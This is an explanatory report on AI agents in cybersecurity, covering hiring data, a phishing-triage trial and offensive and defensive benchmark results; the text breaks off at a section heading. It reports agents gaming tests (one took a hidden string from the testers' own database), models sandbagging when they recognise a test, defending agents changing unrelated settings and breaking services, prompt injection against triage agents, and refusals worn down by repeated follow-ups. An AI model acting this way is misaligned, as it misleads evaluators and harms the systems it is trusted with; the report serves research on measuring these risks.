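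In the Cisco report, the number of postings with a senior title grew by 65.0%, and the number with a junior title by 5.9%. This comparison covers only a small share of the market, because 6.7% of postings have a senior title, 0.7% have a junior one, and the remaining 92.6% have neither.

SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) offers better evidence that employers want experience. In its survey, 72% of respondents named mid-level, senior or expert staff as the hardest to recruit, and only 4% named entry-level staff. Agents are taking over work that beginners do, such as the first look at an alert, so they relieve the shortage at entry level, where it is mildest. They may eventually worsen the shortage of senior staff, since people learned to judge difficult cases by working through thousands of easy ones. SANS calls this a hypothesis, and it will take some years to test.

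### Replacement, budgets or a pause

If the fall in US postings is real, one explanation is that agents are already doing the work, and some evidence supports this. CyberSN's count of postings for penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, fell by nearly half from 2025, and Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that agents are good at parts of that job. Postings for security analysts fell by 11.3% between the second and third quarters of 2026. In a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI, ISC2 (2026) found that 56% thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported in January that security chiefs with flat budgets were moving money from labor into automated tools.

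The timing doesn't fit very well, though, because postings were already below their 2025 level in each of the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Postings for chief information security officers fell by 38.9% from 2025, and employers are unlikely to have given that job to an agent. In the SANS survey, only 16% of respondents said AI was reducing headcount (18% in the full report's chart). The survey also found that AI affects team size and structure at 74% of organizations, but that figure includes teams that grew.

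Tight budgets explain why so many teams stay small better than they explain the swing from 2025 to 2026. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 36% of respondents reported budget cuts and 39% reported hiring freezes, about the same as in 2024. Yet CyberSN's full-year count of US job postings rose by about 16% in 2025. Something other than money must have changed, unless US employers were much better off than ISC2's worldwide sample.

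CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, suggested to Zorz that employers may be waiting, because companies that replace their top executives put open positions on hold until the new ones have set their priorities. This would fit the 19.5% rise in postings for security chiefs between the second and third quarters. It would also fit September, the only month of 2026 with more postings than in 2025, though the difference was fewer than 400. But Diamond was talking about leadership jobs, and she runs a firm that earns money by filling them. There is little evidence that other employers are holding back.

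Budgets probably determine how many people employers hire, and changing plans explain much of the swing in hiring. So far, AI has affected which jobs employers advertise more than how many. If AI replacing analysts turns out to be the main cause of low hiring, postings for analysts should stay low even after budgets recover.

The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on what employers do with the labor that agents save. If a company buys an agent and dismisses two analysts whose work it does, its defenses are cheaper but no stronger. The shortage shrinks only if the company gives those analysts other work or never had analysts doing that work. In May 2026, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders to choose up to three priorities for security investment, and 36% picked AI-powered defense while 25% picked people.

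### A trial with reported phishing emails

The best measurement of how much work an agent can save a security team comes from Microsoft. Many companies ask employees to report suspected phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Analysts in a security operations center, the team that watches for attacks, have to check the reports, and most turn out to be harmless.

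Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that sorts reports of suspected phishing. It is narrower than a coding agent, but the job is ordinary triage, and researchers have rarely tested defensive agents this carefully. Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Pay depended on speed and accuracy. Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups.

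- The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The 56 in the "aware" group saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, along with its verdicts and reasons.
- The 59 in the "blind" group saw the same order as the aware group, but no verdicts and no mention of AI.

The blind group can show how much of any gain comes from putting the right emails first and how much from the agent's advice.

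The main result is that analysts working with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono calculated this figure rather than observing it directly. The aware group checked all 25 emails, and Bono then worked out what would have happened if the agent had closed the emails it considered harmless without human review, as Microsoft's product does.

About 83% of the improvement came from shortening the queue of emails analysts had to review, and 17% came from the agent's verdicts and explanations. Of the 93 emails in the full collection, 11 were malicious, so an agent that sorted them perfectly would cut the number an analyst has to open from 93 to 11, a factor of about 8.5. The measured gain was smaller because analysts with the agent spent more time on each suspicious email.

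The agent sorted this collection perfectly, but it doesn't always. Microsoft's internal tests on larger samples suggest that it catches about 80% of malicious emails and that about 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. With that accuracy, Bono puts the gain at 5.0 times. In a pessimistic scenario with the same accuracy, but where 20% of reports are malicious instead of the usual 12%, the gain falls to 3.1 times because there are fewer harmless emails to skip. The estimate of 5.0 is probably the best guide, since it combines the agent's typical accuracy with the share of malicious emails that Microsoft found.

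#### When the agent is wrong

Bono planted mistakes to see how analysts would react. In each analyst's set, one malicious email carried a false verdict of harmless, with a plausible reason. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the same kind of email in the control group. The aware group missed such emails even though Bono had told them that one in 20 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts was wrong.

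Analysts were more careful when the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious than when it wrongly cleared a malicious one. The aware group agreed with these false warnings 54% of the time, while the control group, which had no agent, made the same mistake 48% of the time. The difference isn't statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts don't simply approve the agent's warnings, and that having them recheck the emails it clears is of little use because they usually agree with it.

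This argument is reasonable on efficiency but less reassuring about safety. If people can't reliably catch the agent's misses, it may make sense to stop asking them to, but some malicious emails will still get through. When the agent was 80% accurate, it and the analysts together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the difference at four percentage points and finds it statistically insignificant. However, Bono had suggested three points as an acceptable margin, and the sample is too small to rule out a larger loss.

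Whether that loss matters depends on how many emails a team could check without the agent. The example below applies the trial's rates to an invented company with 1,000 reports a week, of which 120 are malicious.

| Team | Emails that analysts open | Malicious emails caught |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, time for every report | 1,000 | 95 |
| No agent, time for 300 reports | 300 | 28 |
| Agent at 80% accuracy | 120 | 84 |

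With the agent, a fully staffed team would catch somewhat fewer malicious emails but save most of its time. The understaffed team would catch three times as many with the agent as it would without it, and still have time left over. Each flagged email takes longer to check than an ordinary report, but 120 flagged emails still take far less time than 300 ordinary reports. So the agent is most useful to understaffed teams that are already leaving reports unread.

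Microsoft sells the agent, employs Bono and ran the trial, so an independent replication would be useful. Analysts also worked from screenshots and text files instead of their usual tools, and the planted mistakes were artificial. But random assignment rules out many of the usual flaws of vendor studies, and the paper includes the unflattering figure of 46%.

### Agents in daily security work

Security operations centers handle more than phishing reports. A typical alert might be triggered by a login to an employee's account from an unfamiliar country. An analyst looks up the account, checks whether the IP address appears on lists of known attackers, compares the login with other recent events, and closes the alert or passes it to someone more senior. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, says in the company's report that agents are now generally effective at these repetitive steps. The next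 steps, such as locking the account or cutting a machine off the network, are riskier because a mistake interrupts somebody's work.

There is less evidence about how much time agents save on such alerts. Bono cites an earlier experiment in which AI assistants made security work faster and more accurate, and two Microsoft studies, from 2024 and 2025, that link assistants to improvements in live operations. Live data avoid the artificial setting of a trial, but they make it harder to tell what caused the improvement, because companies that adopt new tools early may be well run and already getting faster.

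In one real case, Hugging Face noticed a break-in with help from its own agents. But the company builds AI tools, so its experience is weak evidence of how much agents would help an ordinary company, and even weaker evidence for a hospital.

Surveys of people who use these tools show much more modest benefits than the Microsoft trial. In the SANS survey, 49% of respondents named spending less time on manual analysis as one of AI's main effects. But in ISC2's 2026 survey of AI users, 35% said they spent less time on hands-on security tasks because of AI, 32% said they spent more, and 33% saw no change. In the same survey, 63% said they were spending more time reviewing AI output, and 65% said they were spending more time deciding when to trust it.

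These answers don't necessarily contradict the trial. Bono's large gain depends on nobody reading the emails that the agent clears, and many organizations apparently check what their AI tools produce. People can also use the time they save to look at alerts they used to ignore, which improves security without making anyone feel less busy. The survey measured what people remember, not how many attacks they stopped.

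Whether the tools feel like help seems to depend on how much time people spend reviewing their output. AI had lowered work-related stress for 48% of ISC2's respondents and raised it for 32%. Of those whose stress rose, 74% were spending more time checking AI output, compared with 57% of those whose stress fell. This is a correlation, and anxious people may check more. But when an agent produces findings faster than people can check them, the backlog moves to review, much as it did when the team in the earlier example wrote patches faster.

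### Obstacles for the smallest teams

For several reasons, the hospital probably won't be the first to buy an agent like the one in Bono's trial, even if such agents are worth most to understaffed teams like its own.

An organization needs people to set up an agent. In mid-2025, 28% of ISC2's respondents said their organizations had built AI tools into security operations, and another 41% said theirs were testing or evaluating them. Cisco's report recommends that an organization decide which systems an agent may reach, require a person's approval for irreversible actions, name someone responsible for the agent, and try it on one kind of alert before giving it more authority. The report also recommends comparing the agent with the organization's analysts during the trial. This advice is sound, but the hospital can't make that comparison because it has no analysts.

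Much of the setup takes about as long for a small organization as for a large one. Suppose it takes 80 hours and the agent then saves three minutes per alert. A company with 2,000 alerts a week saves 100 hours a week and makes up the setup time in a few days. The hospital, with 40 alerts a week, saves two hours a week and needs 40 weeks. These illustrative figures understate the benefit to the hospital if its employee would otherwise have ignored most of the alerts. Murphy and Stone warn that defensive tools take up time before they save any, and this warning applies most strongly to the smallest teams.

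Checking the agent's work also takes staff time. Suppose the employee has one hour a week for the hospital's 40 alerts, and each takes ten minutes to investigate. Without an agent, the employee gets through six. If the agent investigates and the employee needs four minutes to check each result, the employee gets through 15, which leaves 25 unchecked. To cover all 40, the hospital would have to let the agent close alerts by itself, as Microsoft's product does. The organizations with the fewest staff therefore have the strongest reason to leave an agent unsupervised and are the least able to notice its mistakes.

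A lack of expertise probably makes this worse. The planted verdicts in Bono's trial misled professional analysts who knew how often the agent was wrong. The hospital's employee looks after printers and records software and has probably never investigated an intrusion. Ian Molloy, who leads security research at IBM, expects people without expertise in a field to be more likely to keep approving whatever an agent recommends. That seems likely, but Bono's trial can't confirm it because everyone in it was a security analyst.

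Staff may also refuse to use an agent because they fear being blamed for its mistakes, which is understandable even if it may be a poor reason. Half of the AI users ISC2 surveyed said their organization holds a human decision-maker accountable when an AI recommendation turns out badly, and 18% said either that nobody is held accountable or that they don't know who is. Almost a quarter said their employers often expect them to act on AI output without understanding how the AI produced it. If the hospital's employee lets an agent disconnect machines, they take responsibility for a decision that could shut down a ward, but if they do nothing and criminals break in, they can at least say that the hospital never paid for security staff.

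SANS notes that Europe's NIS2 rules allow fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide revenue, which gives the organizations they cover a reason to strengthen their defenses. But the threat of fines may also lead a cautious manager to spend the money on a compliance officer instead of an agent, because the officer's work is easier to show to a regulator.

Finally, a defensive agent is itself a new target. It has to read material that attackers wrote, such as phishing emails, and attackers can hide instructions for the agent in it, which is called prompt injection. If this works on an agent that closes harmless-looking emails, nobody reviews the malicious email. An attacker who fools an agent with permission to change settings may gain some of that permission. Bono's trial used real reported emails and did not test any written specifically to fool the agent, so its figures may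 overstate how accurate the agent would be if criminals knew that many of their targets used it.

Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. SANS mentions an internal AI agent at Meta that set off a data breach in March 2026. Cisco's report cites an IBM finding that 97% of organizations with an AI-related security incident lacked basic controls on access to their AI systems. Without the same figure for organizations that had no incident, we can't tell how much the missing controls contributed. Restricting what an agent may do takes the same scarce expertise as setting it up.

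Small organizations can avoid several of these obstacles by paying a provider to watch their networks. About a fifth of ISC2's 2025 respondents said their organizations outsource work to make up for missing skills, and 19% said they bring in outside service providers. A provider that serves 200 hospitals can set up an agent once, adapt it to each hospital, and employ specialists to check the alerts that matter. If, for illustration, the hospitals split the cost of ten specialists at $100,000 a year each, every hospital pays $5,000 a year, a twentieth of the cost of its own employee. This is probably a hospital's best chance of benefiting from agents soon. The hospital would still have to let the provider disconnect machines on a Saturday night, and an attacker who learned to fool the provider's agent could try the same trick on all 200 hospitals.

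## What tests of AI agents show about attack and defense

Bono's trial tested an agent on a defender's job. Most security tests of AI agents have them attack something, because companies and governments want to know how dangerous a model is before its release. Simple tests cover only one step of an attack, such as finding a flaw. Tests that cover several steps are expensive to build, and very few include anyone who might notice the attack.

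### CTF puzzles

Cybench, which Stanford researchers published in 2024, is a set of 40 puzzles from four capture-the-flag (CTF) security contests for human teams. The agent gets some files or the address of a small server, and a machine where it can run commands, and has to retrieve a hidden string. A program checks the string. In 2024 the best models solved only puzzles that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less, while the hardest puzzle had taken almost 25 hours.

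Cybench is now too easy to show differences between strong models. Epoch AI noted that scores on many older tests were near the maximum by the time GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview came out, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. jc-aiwiki's summary of that analysis lists Cybench among the tests on which Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has also found its tasks becoming too easy. Models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert at least eight hours, but the set has no tasks long enough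 to measure such a model's time horizon properly.

An agent solving a puzzle knows that there is a flaw to find and that it has finished once it finds the hidden string. An attacker looking at the hospital's network has no assurance that a flaw exists and no equivalent sign of success. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives the puzzles' lack of realism, limited complexity and near absence of defensive monitoring as reasons to build harder tests.

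### Flaws in real code

CyberGym tests agents on past flaws in open-source software. The agent gets the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The agent succeeds if the input triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one. For the image library, the testers would tell the agent that the program doesn't check a certain number, and the agent would produce the malformed image. It wouldn't have to discover the flaw or turn the crash into something a criminal could use.

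CVE-Bench, from 2025, tests a later step, in which the agent attacks running web applications that contain critical vulnerabilities from the CVE catalog. The agent succeeds if it causes a specified kind of harm, such as reading a protected file. The best agent in the original study did this for at most 13% of the vulnerabilities, but that figure is now outdated.

Newer tests of exploit ability have largely replaced older ones. When Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic found no public exploit test hard enough for it, and later worked with the academic researchers who built two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The table combines CyberGym and ExploitGym scores from hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's tests, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

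| Model | Month of score (2026) | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 83% | |
| GPT-5.5 | June | 81.8% | 26.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 83.8% | |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June | 85.6% | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | | 42.4% |

The CyberGym scores are within four points of each other, while the best ExploitGym score is almost twice the worst. Models that can all trigger a flaw evidently differ a lot in how well they can exploit it. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Such a gap helps defenders, since a maintainer seldom needs a finished exploit, but Opus 4.6 had a similar gap that Mythos Preview had already closed.

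Another weakness of tests built on published flaws is that the flaws may have appeared in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a set dated June to August 2026, according to noze. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5% to 11.5%. The newer set may be harder, but an obvious suspicion is that the models had memorized write-ups of the older flaws. The lower scores are probably more useful for the hospital, because its exposure window opens when attackers exploit a recent flaw, before much has been written about it.

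FrontierCyber uses challenges that have no published answers. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI companies, gives the agent current off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal, with no planted flaw and no known route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database program that would let an outsider run commands on the server. It built an exploit for a common browser too, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the machine. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

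Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" group. Its better score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that people aren't very good at predicting what a model will find difficult. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" if it has the right tools and access, while Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both statements can be true, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. Few small organizations have fully hardened systems.

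### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a practice network of several machines. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company with about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The agent starts with access to the network. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Neither range has active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for triggering alerts.

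AISI built harder ranges during 2026, in consultation with the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest is Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security controls. AISI didn't plant a route through it, so any model that got in had to find a path the network's designers hadn't intended. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The July result for Opus 5 comes from AISI's contribution to Anthropic's documentation, as onyxdigital recounts in *It was in the system card*.

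| Range | Model | Month (2026) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 5 | July | 8 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
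| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, the same price assumed earlier for an agent's attempt on an illustrative target. It also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes the 12 out of 12 result look somewhat better than it should, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same head start and still failed every time.

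*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of its first two ranges, found that progress rises log-linearly with the computing a model uses during the attack. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore adds roughly the same amount of progress, and the study found no point at which this stopped. A model that scores low on a small computing budget may be limited more by the budget than by its own ability.

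AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, but a low-skill attacker using the public versions would run into them. Attackers can avoid safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. It also estimated that a full-length range run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest model, also got the least far. Nobody knows yet whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models have made since April.

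Outsiders can't easily check most of these results. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentCyberRange* that public tests mostly measure isolated skills, and that few test ranges with several machines are available to other researchers. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on a network with defenses and scored them using traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors instead of the models' own reports. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. But the models had no supporting software, and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that testing models alone materially understates the risk, since attackers will add tools.

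### Attack and repair on the same machines

The tests described so far score attackers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) scored attackers and defenders at once, in 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. Each 15-minute match gave two teams identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, one to defend its own machine and one to attack the opponent's. Teams earned points for capturing hidden strings and for keeping their services running. With two teams per match, attacking and defending agents were each deployed 46 times.

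| Outcome | Deployments (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker captured a user's hidden string | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attacker took full control | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defender identified a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

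Defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3% of deployments, while attacking agents gained access in 28.3%. If agents were equally good at both, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). But in 14 of the 25 deployments where agents patched a flaw, they also lost points for availability. They often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something. When Balassone and colleagues counted a defense as successful only if services also stayed up, the defenders' lead disappeared. It didn't return when they also required that no intruder get in.

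Of the 23 matches, 12 were draws, availability decided 10, and a successful attack decided 1. Balassone and colleagues attribute three victories to captured strings, but in two of those both teams had captured one, so availability decided the winner.

The result is too weak to support Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that agents don't inherently favor attackers, partly because the attacking and defending agents had such different jobs. The defending agent logged in with full administrator rights and could read every file on the machine. The attacking agent got a network address and had to work out from the outside what was running there. Some of the defender's advantage is realistic, since a hospital can also log in to its own machines. However, a careful hospital wouldn't let an agent change anything it liked on a live server, and these tests showed the risk of doing so.

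The sample is also too small to show that the two sides are equal. For the strictest definition of defense, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point lead for defenders to a 29.7-point lead for attackers. A study of this size would miss a true 15-point difference more often than it would detect it. The 46 deployments aren't fully independent, because both teams in a match faced the same machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched something or neither did.

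More fundamentally, the answer depends on what counts as success for each side. Gaining access is the easiest success for an attacker, while the outcome in the last row of the table is the hardest for a defender. If only full control counted as success for attackers, they would have one success and defenders would have seven.

People also had to step in when agents got stuck, so the agents weren't fully autonomous. Alias Robotics, which makes the agents' software, took part in the study, which ends with a call for defenders to adopt that software. Hack The Box closed this type of contest in June 2025, so nobody can rerun the same matches with a 2026 model.

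#### BountyBench

BountyBench, another Stanford project from 2025, compares attack and repair without a live opponent. It uses 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid bug bounties, which are rewards to outside researchers. In each task, an agent has to detect a flaw, exploit one that the testers describe, or patch one. A patch counts only if it stops the known exploit and the software still passes its checks.

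Anthropic's Claude Code detected flaws in 5% of cases, exploited them in 57.5% and patched them in 87.5%. OpenAI's Codex CLI also detected 5%, exploited 32.5% and patched 90%. In this test, the agents did better at patching than at exploiting even when the patched software had to keep working. This is probably because they were told which flaw to fix and could change a few lines, while the agents in the matches had to search a whole machine and changed other things too. If so, coding agents are good at repair once somebody has done the triage. The 5% detection rate is badly out of date, as Mythos Preview's thousands of findings show.

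#### Defending agents in 2026

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put defending agents into simulated networks, where they strengthened settings, watched for intrusions and responded to attacks in progress. The defending agents cut the attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario, and stopped every attack in several setups. A smaller model that an organization can run on its own computers did as well as a leading one in multiple scenarios, and in one complex case it detected the attacker ten times faster. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company might be able to use such a model. These results are more encouraging for defenders than those of the 2025 matches, but the attackers' success rate doesn't measure how often a defending agent disconnects a ward by mistake.

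### When agents have to choose a target

Low-skill attackers need an agent that can decide where to look for flaws, because they can't do this well themselves. In mid-to-late 2025, the security companies Wiz and Irregular tested this ability on ten websites they built with flaws modeled on real cases, such as an airline's exposed documentation and a bank's leaking server. They hid a string in each site for the agents to find. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine.

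Six of the nine solved challenges cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10, including failed runs. Companies had paid bounties of $2,000 to $27,500 for most of the original flaws. The agents solved the three more expensive challenges in only 30% to 60% of runs, but an attacker can afford to keep trying at about $2 a run.

Wiz Research and Irregular then pointed the agents at the domain that hosted all the websites, without saying which site to attack. The agents jumped from site to site, tested superficial problems and often dropped promising leads. They no longer found all nine flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

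That still left the price between $1 and $10, which is too low to protect anyone. The cost of searching sites that have no usable flaw matters more. For illustration, if one website in 1,000 has a flaw the agent can use, and the agent spends $2 on each site, each success costs $2,000 on average. Wiz Research and Irregular therefore calculate the cost of mass scanning separately. Their prices also leave out the cost of building the agent and of any human supervision.

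In a real investigation, an agent also failed to look beyond the leads it was given. A monitoring system had flagged odd activity on a customer's server, and the investigators gave the agent three directories they had already found there. The agent spent an hour and about 500 actions on sophisticated attacks against those three. A human investigator started over with a longer list of possible addresses and within about five minutes found an administration page that still accepted its default password. Similarly, the one website that no agent solved had its password in the company's public code history, where the agents never looked.

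Later results have overturned much of this. Stanford researchers gave an agent called ARTEMIS, six other AI agents and ten human testers access to the university's network of about 8,000 devices. ARTEMIS found nine vulnerabilities, 82% of its reports were valid, and it did better than nine of the ten people, according to Euronews (2025). Whenever it found a lead, it started a sub-agent to investigate while it went on scanning. Dropping leads had hurt the agents in the Wiz and Irregular test, and better software around the model seems to have fixed much of that problem. The Zero Energy test also supports this, because the models had to find their own route through it. Neither test required an agent to choose which organization to attack or work out how to make money from the break-in.

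### From a test score to a live network

Some results clearly carry over to real networks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier ranges, may also be a fairly good model of the hospital, which has nobody watching its network. The usual objection to these ranges is that real companies do have people watching.

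There is much less evidence about how agents perform on monitored networks. Irregular's short tasks include a group on evading detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of these on average and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, although Astra did far better on long attack scenarios (59% against 27%). So the skill an attacker most needs against a watchful company barely improved from Sol to Astra. This is weak evidence, because the full set has only 22 tasks. If the result holds up, a perfect score on Zero Energy overstates the danger to an organization whose staff notice intrusions and react in time.

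Scores can also misstate an agent's ability. In the Wiz and Irregular test, one agent gave up on the website, found an open port in its own test environment and took the hidden string from the testers' database. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly exploit such loopholes and can tell a test from real use. Exploiting a loophole makes a model look better at the intended task than it is, while a model that recognizes a test might score below its ability by holding back.

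Defensive test results take more human help to reproduce in practice. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of its own research platform, and its staff fixed several real problems. This is good evidence that agents can help defenders on real systems, but the exercise required engineering, security and cyber teams, none of which the hospital has.

Tests require much less of a patch than organizations do. In the attack/defense matches, one agent found the flaw, changed the machine and restarted the service. It needed no one's permission, and no patients depended on the result. If it broke something, its team lost points. A software maker has to be sure that a repair works for every customer, and a repair that removes the symptom may leave the flaw. Endor Labs tests whether agents can fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. Claude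 Fable 5 produced working code in 59.8% of cases, but the code was also secure in only 19.0%. Endor Labs sells code-security tools, so it has an interest in low scores, but a test that checks only whether the program still runs would have counted many of those failures as successes.

After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organizations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The hospital took 60 days to patch. A high score for patching on CTF machines or on BountyBench does not measure how much an agent could shorten that delay.

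## How much agents help unskilled attackers

Specialists set up the agents that beat AISI's ranges. An unskilled attacker has to work without specialists, so a model's best laboratory score isn't enough to tell how much the attacker would gain from it.

Security professionals call unskilled attackers "script kiddies" because they run other people's tools without understanding how they work. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that computers have separated the ability to do something from the skill it once required. The number of potential attackers grew as ready-made tools spread, and AI is speeding up that growth. The essay argues that unskilled people are especially worrying because they lack the years of professional training that usually teach restraint along with skill.

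### New successes, speed and delegation

Suppose an untrained teenager wants to break into the hypothetical hospital while the image library is still unpatched. AI could help in three ways.

- The teenager succeeds at something new. A chatbot explains what the patch changed, and after a week of questions the teenager has a working exploit instead of giving up on the first evening.
- The teenager does something feasible faster. Trying common passwords on the hospital's login page would have taken a weekend, and with AI it takes an afternoon.
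- The teenager delegates the whole job. One sentence tells an agent to get into the hospital's network, and the agent works through the night without further help.

Agents add attackers when they let people succeed at attacks they couldn't carry out alone, and they let each attacker make more attempts when they speed up the work. Delegating attacks to agents has both effects. The number of attacks then depends more on money and access to a model than on anyone's skill or working hours, so delegation is the biggest threat to organizations that a shortage of skilled attackers used to protect.

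Trials with human participants are good at showing whether AI helps people succeed at attacks they would otherwise fail at, or work faster, since researchers can compare people who have AI with people who don't. But these trials can easily miss how much of an attack people could hand over to AI. Participants with a chatbot have to read its advice, type the commands and describe what happened, so the attack stops wherever they get lost, even if the model could have finished it with direct access to the machine. Researchers could give participants an agent instead, but a trial takes months to run and publish, and by then the agent is out of date.

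### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned the research organization RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Some participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, in some cases including cybersecurity. Half got AI tools, and the rest worked without them.

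The AI tools were chatbots running leading 2025 models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants faced three attack chains, each a series of questions that made up a complete attack. They covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
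|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points more often | 5 percentage points more often |
| Time to finish a challenge, among those who finished | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

AI's effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

An effect of 18 points would still be large, but a trial of this size could hardly have confirmed it. For illustration, if half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and 48% of those with AI finished the easiest chain compared with 30% of those without, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 39 points. That result is compatible with AI making no difference or more than doubling the number of novices who succeed. The evidence that novices gained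 more than technical participants is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates.

Another problem is that the speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have run out of time, their long times count in the AI group, while equally slow people in the control group are left out. The comparison would then understate how much AI helped. But with so few finishers, one or two unusually quick people in the AI group could easily make it overstate the help instead.

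AI helped novices most on the first questions of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or enough motivation to keep going, more than an advantage at every step. That could matter outside the laboratory, where many would-be attackers presumably give up early, although answering the first questions isn't enough to break into a system.

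The models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI. Of those refused, 40% (a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The same models might therefore have helped more without safeguards.

### The same challenges, given to an agent

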